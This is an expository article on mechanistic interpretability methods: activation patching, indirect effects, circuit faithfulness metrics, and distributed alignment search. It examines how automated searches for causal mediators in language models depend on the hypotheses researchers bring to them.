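# Automated search for causal mediators in neural networks and its dependence on prior hypotheses

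## Causal mediators and how their effects are measured

A neural network computes its output from its input through millions of small arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers in those steps, and nobody decides in advance what any one of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they do. Much of their work aims to find which internal parts of the network produce a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. These parts are mediators, since the input affects the output through them.

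Modern networks have too many parts for a person to check by hand, so researchers write algorithms to search them. Most of these algorithms first need the researcher to supply a full guess at how the network solves the task, a labelled dataset, or just some example prompts and a way of scoring the answers. Anything the researcher assumes at this stage is a prior hypothesis, and it restricts what the search can find. To judge how much the results depend on it, we first need to know how researchers measure a mediator's effect.

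### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at every token position and adds the result to that vector. Interpretability researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, which are set in training, stay the same.

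Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between positions, for example from a name near the beginning of a sentence to the last word. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

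*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "neuron" for any single number in one of these vectors. A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, such as twice the first minus half of the fifth, with the same weights for every input. The network's computation graph has a node for every component and an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. Because each component takes the running total as input, it receives the output of every component before it, and the graph has a great many edges.

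### Causing an output and correlating with it

The word "mediator" comes from causal mediation analysis, a method in statistics. In its stock example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug therefore has a direct effect on health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought this analysis to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Other researchers had already forced neurons on or off in translation systems and image generators. The paper contributed a systematic way to score how much of a behaviour passes through each component.

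Their case study was gender stereotyping. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. This increase, about 93 times the original value, is the total effect of changing the word, but it gives no information about where in the network the change happens. To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt and set a single mediator to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the mediator at its "nurse" value.

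Causal effects are much easier to measure in networks than in patients. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they have to estimate its effects from averages over groups. But anyone with access to a network's internals can rerun it on the same sentence with any intervention.

Before causal methods spread, researchers usually studied activations with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

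For example, in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a probe might well be able to read off from the last layer's output at "apple" which of the two names has occurred only once. But information moves between positions only through attention heads, and there are no heads after the last layer, so nothing in that vector can affect the prediction after "to". Overwriting the vector with zeros would leave that prediction exactly the same, so the probe would have found a correlate of the answer that has no causal role in producing it.

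Real cases are rarely so clear-cut, since most activations have some path to the output. Mueller and colleagues warn in their survey that probes return many false positives for this reason. One remedy is to shift the activations along the direction a probe relies on and check whether the output changes.

### Patching

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: pick whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They generated prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. IOI has since become one of the field's standard test cases, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues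 (2025) generated 40,000 instances of it for *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods.

The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, although it gave that name an average probability of only 49%. Other measurements are lower. GPT-2 small scores 92% on the MIB benchmark, which uses a stricter test where the right name has to score higher than every other token, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The model's measured performance depends a good deal on the score and the prompts.

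Now suppose someone wants to know whether a particular attention head, call it head A, helps to produce "Mary". A patching experiment (also called an interchange intervention) needs two prompts. The base input is the one the network will process:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"

The source input supplies the replacement value:

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to"

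The right answer to the source input is "John". The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the output of head A, then runs it on the base input, replaces head A's output with the recorded one, and lets everything downstream recompute. The base prompt still has John giving the apple, but head A's output now comes from the prompt in which Mary gives it.

The table shows what might happen. The numbers are invented.

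| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input, no intervention | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Source input, no intervention | 12.6 | 16.1 | −3.5 |
| Base input, head A patched | 14.8 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Base input, head B patched | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Base input, head C patched | 16.4 | 12.1 | 4.3 |

The indirect effect of a mediator is the change in the score that results from the swap. In the notation of Mueller and colleagues' survey, lightly simplified:

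IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the base input, z is the mediator and m is the score. The mediator takes the value z₁ on x without intervention, and z₂ is the replacement value. The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets the value instead of letting the network compute it. For head A the indirect effect is 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, out of a total effect of 7.0 from changing the whole prompt. Head B has an indirect effect of zero, even if a probe could read information from it. Head C has an indirect effect of −0.8. Patching it makes "Mary" more likely, so on the base input the head was making the right answer less likely.

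The sign of the effect is a convention. Some authors subtract in the other order, so a positive effect in one paper may correspond to a negative one in another. Vig and colleagues also divide by the original score.

The replacement value matters more. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the options: setting the activation to zero, adding random noise, using its average over many prompts, or taking its value from a source input. Zero is the simplest but is arbitrary. Later components may rely on an activation having its typical value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they tried zeros. A value from a source input is one the network actually produces, and using it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. The base and source prompts above differ only in who does the giving, so the experiment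 isolates that fact. A source prompt with three unrelated names would also remove the identity of Mary and John, and could give the same head a different indirect effect.

An experimenter must also choose how much of the network receives the replacement. In the experiment above, every later component received the patched output of head A. Miller and colleagues contrast this with edge patching, in which only one component receives the replacement and the rest receive the original. Edge patching is more precise because it tests a single connection, but testing every connection takes more compute because there are many more connections than components.

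A single prompt pair is also weak evidence for any conclusion. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, exact indirect effects vary so much between individual inputs that a component's effect behaves like a random variable. Researchers therefore usually average over many pairs, which still gives only an estimate.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Behaviours usually involve several components working together. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as responsible for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. To test a circuit, the experimenter replaces the activations of everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness, and one common formula for it, which the MIB benchmark uses, is

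faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(G) is the average score of the full network, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit C replaced, and m(∅) is the score with everything replaced, which amounts to an empty circuit. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the empty circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means that it reaches the same score as the full network.

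In the invented example, the full network has a logit difference of 3.5. With every component patched from the source input (the empty circuit), the network behaves as it would on that input and scores −3.5. If a circuit scores 2.8, its faithfulness is (2.8 + 3.5) / 7.0 = 0.9. Miller and colleagues also describe a simpler formula, inspired by Wang and colleagues' circuit study, that leaves out the empty circuit and divides the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. This formula gives the same circuit 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so two papers can report different numbers for the same experiment.

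Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1 because some components push against the right answer, as head C did. A circuit that leaves out head C loses that opposition and might score 4.2, above the full network, for a faithfulness of 1.1. A circuit that consists mostly of components like head C could score −4.2, below the empty circuit, for a faithfulness of −0.1. In a real network, GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that reliably lower the score of the correct name. They speculated that these heads help avoid large penalties for wrong answers by making the model's predictions less confident.

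Whether a faithfulness of 1.1 is better than 1.0 depends on what the circuit is for. The higher score is better if the aim is to find the components that help with the task. If the aim is to explain what the network does, 1.1 is as far off as 0.9, because the circuit has omitted part of what the network does. The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues scores the two aims separately. It computes faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them, and plots it as a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition in locating circuits, uses the same two scores.

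### Why nobody can test every candidate

The simplest way to search for mediators is to measure every candidate and keep those with the largest effects. This is feasible for single components in a small network. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing each of them takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair. Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey that this search requires no guess about how the network solves the task, only prompts and a score. But the number of runs grows quickly with finer units. Exact patching of single edges takes a number of runs proportional to the number of edges, and in the MIB benchmark Mueller and colleagues managed it only on the two smallest of their four language models.

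More computing power would fix that problem, but the effects of single components can still badly misrepresent their joint effect. In a toy case from Wang and colleagues, a network has two parallel routes to the right answer, and either is enough. Patching a component on either route leaves the other to produce "Mary", so the indirect effect is zero. A search that tests one component at a time will therefore discard both routes, although together they are the whole mechanism.

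When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The effects of single heads come closer to adding up for some other behaviours. For gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that the sum of these effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads at once. Researchers can't know whether single-head effects will add up without testing some combinations.

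There are also too many combinations to test them all. Each neuron is either in a set or out of it, so n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take around 7 × 10²⁶ years. Searching over neurons would take even longer, because a network has far more neurons than heads.

Vig and colleagues tried two shortcuts for choosing a set of heads. Their top-k method ranks heads by their individual effects and takes the best k. Their greedy method repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect. They found that intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. Picking ten heads greedily takes about 1,400 tests, while testing every possible set of ten would take more than 700 trillion. However, neither method is certain to find the best set, and both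 can fail on the two parallel routes because no first step along either route increases the effect.

All of this assumes that neurons or heads are the right units, and they may not be. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The survey by Mueller and colleagues gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. The concept a researcher wants may instead lie along a direction that combines many neurons. Even two neurons define a plane with infinitely many directions, so exhaustive search is impossible in principle.

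Researchers therefore use optimisation. They describe a candidate with adjustable numbers. These can be the weights that define a direction, or a mask with one number per component that sets how far to keep or patch it. Calculus gives the slope of the score with respect to all of these numbers at once. The algorithm uses the slope to adjust each number slightly to improve the score, and repeats this thousands of times. Because it doesn't test most candidates, it works in spaces too large to check one by one, but it can get stuck at a mediocre solution, and two runs may end in different places.

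Some algorithms, such as sparse autoencoders, use optimisation without labels to produce a finite set of directions, which researchers can then test one by one. Optimisation methods that search for the mediators of a particular behaviour follow the slope of a target that the researcher defines. The researcher chooses the pairs of prompts, which outputs count as correct after a patch, and sometimes which intermediate variable the patch is meant to change.

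## What a search must be told in advance

In the 2024 preprint of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues wrote that current optimisation methods "can only search for causal nodes given a clear pre-existing causal hypothesis", labelled data, or both. The methods can score a hypothesis, but they don't indicate what it should be or specifically how it is wrong.

The version that *Computational Linguistics* published in March 2026 is more careful. Mueller and colleagues dropped the words "only" and "clear" and added contrasting pairs of inputs to the list, so a method may now need labelled data, contrasting pairs, a causal hypothesis, or some combination. They also narrowed the complaint about diagnosis to negative results, saying that a failed search doesn't show what is wrong with the hypothesis. The addition matters because contrasting pairs require much less of the researcher,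 who can write two prompts that differ in one word without any idea of how the network processes them.

Both versions make the claim about supervised searches, which they define as those that learn parameters and require labelled data or a proposed causal model. The first half of the claim is therefore close to true by definition. The substantive half is that the methods neither supply the hypothesis nor show how to fix it.

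This is a drawback only for some purposes. Mueller and colleagues discuss a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. A researcher who asks whether the model represents truthfulness already has a hypothesis, and a supervised search is a sensible way to test it. For predicting when the model will fail, where the researcher has no mechanism in mind, Mueller and colleagues recommend an unsupervised method, which may find unexpected mechanisms. For correcting specific wrong answers, they suggest an exhaustive search over layers or their submodules, since an edit can work even if nobody understands how the model answers.

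### The argument behind the claim

Mueller and colleagues present the dependence on hypotheses as a limitation and don't derive it. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

1. An optimiser needs a target output for each intervention.
2. When the intervention changes an intermediate variable, only a causal model can supply that target.
3. The score therefore measures agreement with that causal model.
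4. Neither a high score nor a low score identifies a better causal model.

The target output comes from the causal model, as the survey's addition example shows. In the proposed model, the network adds the tens column, adds the ones column, and keeps a separate variable for whether to carry a one. Suppose the base input is 13 + 8, which the network answers with 21, and the source input is 24 + 5, which it answers with 29. Only the base sum has a carry, so patching in the carry variable from the source should give 11. The tens column still adds to 1 and the ones digit is still 1, but nothing carries over. Neither run of the network produced 11, so the researcher works it out by changing the carry in the causal model.

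The network may instead have no separate carry and add the sum of the ones column (11 for the base, 9 for the source) directly to the tens. Under this causal model, patching the source's sum into the base should give 10 + 9 = 19. Both causal models get every addition right without interventions, so correct answers alone don't show whether to train towards 11 or 19.

Choosing a better source does not remove the need for a causal model. Mueller and colleagues advise using pairs that differ in the variable of interest and, ideally, in nothing else. The sum 10 + 1 has the same tens total and final digit as 13 + 8, and differs only in the carry. Its answer, 11, is also the target, so the researcher can read the target off the source run, but needs the causal model to choose the pair. The pair is also less informative, because the rival causal model predicts 11 for it too, and copying an entire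 layer from the source would give the same answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses optimisation to match the variables of a causal model to subspaces of a network's activations, defines its score in terms of its target. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use the causal model to compute the target output for every training example. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of patching experiments in which the network's output matches the causal model's. A high IIA means that the network behaves as the causal model predicts when it is patched in the subspaces the search found.

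A low score doesn't show how to improve the causal model, because it has many possible causes. The hypothesis may be wrong, or the search may have looked in the wrong layer, used too few dimensions or too little data, or settled on a mediocre solution. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With the same causal model and number of dimensions, the best of three searches reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer and 57% in the second, not far above guessing. Someone who had tried only the second layer might have rejected a hypothesis that fits the first layer perfectly.

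A causal model can also score highly when another model would describe the network better. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, a language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one word changed, such as "taxi" to "car". A causal model with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second scored 100%. A further search then split the supposed representation of that relation almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the network appeared to be storing the two words rather than the relation between them.

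The fourth premise is true of a single score, but an experiment also produces individual answers. If a search for the carry variable failed and the patched network kept answering 19 where the causal model predicted 11, the wrong answers would be a strong clue that the network stores the whole sum of the ones column. Someone would still have to look at those answers and think of that explanation. Testing several causal models also helps, and Geiger and colleagues tried three for each of their tasks, but this only ranks the models that someone has proposed.

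### Which methods escape the argument

DAS fits all four premises. Most other methods avoid at least one.

Patching each component in turn needs no target output, because an indirect effect is the change in a score, whether up or down. The same holds for gradient attribution, which quickly approximates all the effects at once from the slope of the score, and for circuit discovery methods that rank connections by such effects. The argument's first premise is false of these methods, so the rest of the argument doesn't apply to them.

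Probes and sparse autoencoders use optimisation, but their training involves no interventions. A probe learns to predict labels, and a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations. The first premise doesn't apply to them either, but researchers still have to test the results by patching.

Component masks need a target for each intervention, but the target doesn't have to come from a full causal model. If the aim is to find a circuit that preserves the network's behaviour, the target can be the network's own unpatched output. The second premise then doesn't hold for the mask, and the mask's score measures how closely the circuit's output matches the network's.

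Training a mask still depends partly on prior hypotheses when the mask is meant to find components with a particular role. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, that fetch the value of a variable in simple arithmetic. They gave the search a list of base prompts, source prompts and target answers. In some cases the source had a different value for the variable, and patching was supposed to change the answer to the source's answer. In others the source had a different operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, and patching was supposed to leave the answer unchanged. A mask trained only on the first kind of case produced the desired answer 93% of the time on new examples of that kind, but it selected a group of late MLPs, whereas a mask trained on both kinds selected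 mostly attention heads in the middle layers.

So the list of effects supplied much of what a causal model would have. Davies and colleagues never wrote down how LLaMA-13B does arithmetic, but they had a definite idea of what one step should respond to and what it should ignore. The second premise holds if "causal model" covers any claim about what should happen to the output when one particular variable changes, but it is too strong if the term means a complete graph of the task.

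### Kinds of prior hypothesis

A full causal model is the most demanding input. It specifies the intermediate variables, the values they can take and the rules that connect them. Mueller and colleagues warn that writing the model and collecting suitable data may take a lot of human effort if the researcher can't anticipate the mechanism. They suggest probing as a less precise fallback.

Probing requires labels for one concept but no hypothesis about how the network uses it. The labels still define the concept, though. For a concept such as toxicity or bias, people may disagree about how to label many inputs, and the probe learns whichever version of the concept the labels reflect.

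Contrasting prompts involve no labels for intermediate concepts, but the difference between the prompts limits what the search can find. For example, the prompts might be "The key" and "The keys", and the score might be the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to whether the subject is singular or plural. It misses a component that is needed to produce any verb if that component behaves identically on both prompts. In the survey's terms, such pairs give high precision and low recall.

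Replacing each activation with its average over many texts needs no prompt pairs, but it catches components that matter for any reason. For example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" could make "is" less likely after "The dog", but finding that neuron wouldn't explain how the network matches verbs to subjects in general. Prompt pairs are easiest to design when a variable has two values. When it has many, it's unclear which source prompts would reveal all the relevant components.

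The output score is a hypothesis about which part of the behaviour matters. In the IOI task, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" does not change when a component raises both equally. A component that leads the network to predict a name, instead of "the" or "his", could therefore be essential to the behaviour but have an indirect effect of zero on this score. Many current methods also need a clear division between right and wrong answers, though Mueller and colleagues point out that causal mediation analysis itself does not.

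Every method also requires the researcher to decide something about the unit, location and size of the mediator. A search over attention heads can't return a direction that combines several heads. In DAS, researchers choose the layer and the number of dimensions, though they often try several. Davies and colleagues searched over whole heads and MLPs, and patched only what each contributed at the last token. They also had to set the strength of a penalty that limits how many components the mask selects. They chose a strength that selected about ten, because with many fewer the mask no longer produced the right effects.

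The remaining assumption, that the network performs the same computation on every example, is easy to miss because no one has to specify it. Circuit discovery methods usually score every connection on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and return one circuit. If half the examples rely on one mechanism and half on another, the average will mix the two. Fitting a single probe, mask or DAS subspace to a whole dataset involves a similar assumption.

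The table sets the main methods against these inputs.

| Method | Causal model | Concept labels | Contrasting prompts | Output score or target | Unit, location and size | One mechanism for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each component | No | No | Usually; averages or zeros also work | Score | Type of component | Yes, if effects are averages |
| Circuit discovery | No | No | Usually | Score | Type of component; circuit size or required faithfulness | Yes |
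| Probe | No | Yes | No | Neither | Layer | Yes, one encoding of the concept |
| Component mask for a role | Partial: a list of effects | No | Yes | Target for each pair | Type of component; token position; penalty on size | Yes |
| DAS | Yes | Follow from the causal model | Yes | Target from the causal model | Layer; number of dimensions | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | No | Neither, until someone tests the directions on a task | Layer; number of directions | No |

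Some columns matter more than others. A wrong causal model can commit the whole search to a variable that the network never computes, whereas a researcher can often correct a poor choice of layer by rerunning the search at a different one. Having fewer requirements also doesn't make a method preferable. Sparse autoencoders need the least in advance, but they return a large collection of unlabelled directions, and a person or another language model then has to work out what each one represents.

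### Two meanings of "hypothesis-driven"

Mueller and colleagues use "mechanistic hypothesis" to mean a well-defined guess about how a model accomplishes a task. Hypothesis-driven work begins with such a guess. Wang and colleagues did this by hand on IOI, proposing roles for groups of attention heads and designing interventions to test them. DAS automates part of this process.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) call circuit discovery hypothesis-driven if it takes a dataset for one task and returns one circuit, because this assumes, without saying so, that a single mechanism handles every example. A method can be hypothesis-driven in this sense even if the researcher has no idea what that mechanism is.

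A method can be hypothesis-driven in one of the two senses but not the other. According to the survey, an algorithm that ranks connections by their average effect needs no causal hypothesis, but Rai and colleagues treat it as a standard example of hypothesis-driven discovery. DAS is hypothesis-driven in both senses when it fits one causal model to a whole dataset, while sparse autoencoders are hypothesis-driven in neither.

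Rai and colleagues have evidence that their assumption of a single mechanism can fail. When they found circuits separately for two variants of the same task, both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. To address this, they group examples by which connections matter for each one, then look for a circuit in each group. This removes the assumption but adds others. The grouping only makes sense if the estimated importance of each connection reflects the computation the model performs, and a person or an algorithm must choose the number of groups. In their tests within a single task, they set that number to the number of variants they had put into the data.

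## Matching a hypothesised variable to a subspace of activations

Because DAS starts from a causal model, it can test a much more specific claim than patching a whole layer or attention head can. It can show that a few directions in a layer act like one named variable, such as "these two objects are the same", when researchers copy the values along those directions from one input to another.

In earlier tests of causal models, researchers paired each variable with a group of neurons and tried the pairings one by one. If the network spreads the variable over many neurons that also carry other information, every pairing can fail, and the researcher may reject a correct causal model. Geiger and colleagues therefore designed DAS to use gradient descent to find directions instead of neurons.

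### How the search works

A researcher who runs DAS goes through six steps:

1. Write a causal model of the task with at least one intermediate variable.
2. Choose many pairs of base and source inputs, and compute each target by running the causal model on the base input with the variable set to its source value.
3. Run the network on both inputs, record its activations at one chosen place (such as one layer at one token position), and rotate both vectors.
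4. Replace some coordinates of the rotated base vector with the same coordinates of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the network, and let the later layers compute an answer.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the target becomes more probable, and repeat with other pairs. The network and the causal model never change.

Rotating an activation vector loses no information, because it only describes the same point with new axes. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neuron activations. Swapping one rotated coordinate therefore changes the activations only along one direction. Swapping several changes them within a subspace that has one dimension for each coordinate swapped.

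In symbols, slightly simplified, the new activation is

h′ = R⁻¹( m ∘ R h_s + (1 − m) ∘ R h_b )

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs and R is the rotation. The mask m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each coordinate to keep, and ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the causal model has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can take its value from a different source input. Geiger and colleagues restrict R to rotations so that the search can't stretch or shrink the activations.

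### An example with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. The task is logical "and", where the answer is true only if both inputs are true. Their causal model copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". The network has two hidden neurons, whose weights rotate the inputs by 20°:

h₁ = cos 20° · x₁ − sin 20° · x₂

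h₂ = sin 20° · x₁ + cos 20° · x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

An input is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network answers "true" if the output is above zero. It gets all four cases right:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | False |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

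h₁ does not stand for V₁, even though the first input has the larger weight in it. With [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, V₁ changes to true in the causal model and V₂ is already true, so the target is "true". But patching h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". Someone who tested only single neurons might conclude that the network doesn't use V₁ at all.

We can instead rotate the hidden vector by −20° before patching. This undoes the network's rotation, so the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.08, which matches the target. The first attempt failed because h₂ also contains part of x₁, and patching h₁ left that part at its old value.

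There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source from the four inputs. Patching h₁ gives the wrong answer only for the pair above, so this alignment has an IIA of 15/16, or about 94%, even though it mixes up the two variables. The rotated alignment scores 100%, but so does any alignment that undoes between about 14° and 23° of rotation, because errors this small don't change the sign of any output. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't determine the exact direction, even in this tiny network.

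### The loss and the score

In a real network nobody knows the right angle, so DAS has to learn R. It minimises the loss

L(R) = − Σ log p_R( C(b, s) )

over all training pairs of a base b and a source s. C(b, s) is the causal model's answer after the swap, and p_R is the probability that the patched network gives to that answer. This is the cross-entropy loss, which language models also use in training. IIA instead counts exact matches:

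IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N_R(b, s) = C(b, s) ]

Here N_R(b, s) is the patched network's answer, n is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Counting agreements gives no useful gradient, so DAS trains on cross-entropy, but researchers report IIA.

The two can differ, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the push towards the target gets stronger, even after the answer is already right. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that directions trained this way often move the output further than copying the entire activation does, so a larger effect is not by itself better evidence.

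According to Geiger and colleagues, the causal model can be a partial graph, provided that it defines the variables to swap and the researcher can generate inputs on which their values differ. Computational demands limit which activations the researcher can search. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues rotated only the vector from which the network makes its final classification. Rotating the vectors at all positions together would have required a matrix with about 15.4 billion entries.

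### Testing rival causal models on the same network

The network from the previous section that compares two pairs of objects shows how DAS can distinguish between causal models that solve the task equally well. In this task, which psychologists call hierarchical equality, the correct output is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but false for (A, B, C, C). Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, until it made no errors on objects it had not seen in training.

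They then wrote three causal models. One computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. Another has a variable only for the left pair. The last stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. For each causal model, Geiger and colleagues trained rotations on 640,000 examples of swaps. The best results in the first layer were:

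| Causal model | DAS | Brute-force search over neurons | Nearest neuron-aligned match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Half of the targets are "true", so guessing scores about 0.50. DAS found a perfect match for the two equalities and almost no match for the identity of the first object, although both searches used the same network and the same numbers of dimensions. The high score for the left equality alone is expected, because that causal model is a less detailed version of the one with both equalities.

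Geiger and colleagues also searched the left-equality subspace for a smaller part that stores the first object, and scored 0.51. So the network seems to store whether the objects match in that subspace, but not the objects themselves, unlike BERT in the language inference experiment.

The brute-force search is a weak baseline, though, because it tried only groups of neighbouring neurons. The layer has 32 neurons, so it tested 32 groups, which took about half a minute, while DAS took more than eight minutes. Testing every group of 16 neurons would require about 600 million tests and take some 19 years at the same speed. The last column of the table comes from rounding the rotation that DAS learned to the closest match between directions and single neurons. For the two equalities this scored 0.73, so the brute-force search must have missed at least one better group. DAS therefore finds a match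 that quick searches over neurons miss, but the experiment doesn't prove that no group of neurons would do as well.

The perfect score is the best of three runs, measured on the training data. This is probably harmless, since a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters and could hardly memorise 640,000 examples. The perfect score also required large subspaces. In the 16-neuron layer, IIA was 0.88 with one dimension for each equality, 0.97 with two, and 1.00 only with eight, at which point the two variables took up the whole layer.

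### Learning the number of dimensions

The results above depend on how many dimensions each variable gets, and in principle a researcher should try every number. For a vector of 1,024 activations that means up to 1,024 searches at each location. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. It replaces the fixed ones and zeros of the mask with a smooth function of two adjustable boundaries:

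m_k = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so m_k is close to 1 for coordinates between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 elsewhere. The number β sets how sharp the edges are. Wu and colleagues begin with β = 50, which blurs each edge over roughly 200 coordinates, so a small shift in a boundary changes the loss and gradient descent can adjust it. They lower β to 0.1 by the end of training, which makes the edges almost sharp. For testing, they round every m_k to 0 or 1.

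Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to say yes only if a price lies between two amounts, and then gives a price. Alpaca gets this right 85% of the time. They proposed four causal models for this task. The table gives the best IIA across the layers and token positions they tried, and the approximate score with a random rotation instead of a learned one.

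| Causal model | Variable to find | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower amount? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower amount? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the two amounts | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two amounts as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

One of their examples shows how demanding the test can be. The base prompt asks whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source prompt asks whether $9.50 is between $3.50 and $8.50. The correct answer to both is "no", but the source price is above its lower bound. If only that fact is copied into the base prompt's computation, the target answer becomes "yes", because $1.50 now counts as above the lower bound and is already below $7.50. Copying the entire activation should produce another "no",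 so only a subspace that separates the two comparisons can pass.

The first two causal models did far better than random rotations, and Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca solves the task with two true-or-false variables, one for each boundary. The two-variable model's slightly lower score isn't evidence against it, since they found that matching two variables at once is harder. The causal model always gives the right answer, but Alpaca makes mistakes even without patching, and its accuracy of 0.85 mostly limits the IIA. A score of 0.86 therefore doesn't mean that the causal model is wrong 14% of the time. The left boundary's score of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's accuracy because a patch occasionally puts the network in a better state than its own computation did.

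The evidence against the other two causal models is weaker. They beat random rotations by only about 0.1, but *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that intermediate scores are especially hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues also searched only from the price to the end of the prompt, plus one earlier token as a control. The two amounts come before the price, so if Alpaca computed their midpoint and kept it at those earlier tokens, this search would have missed it.

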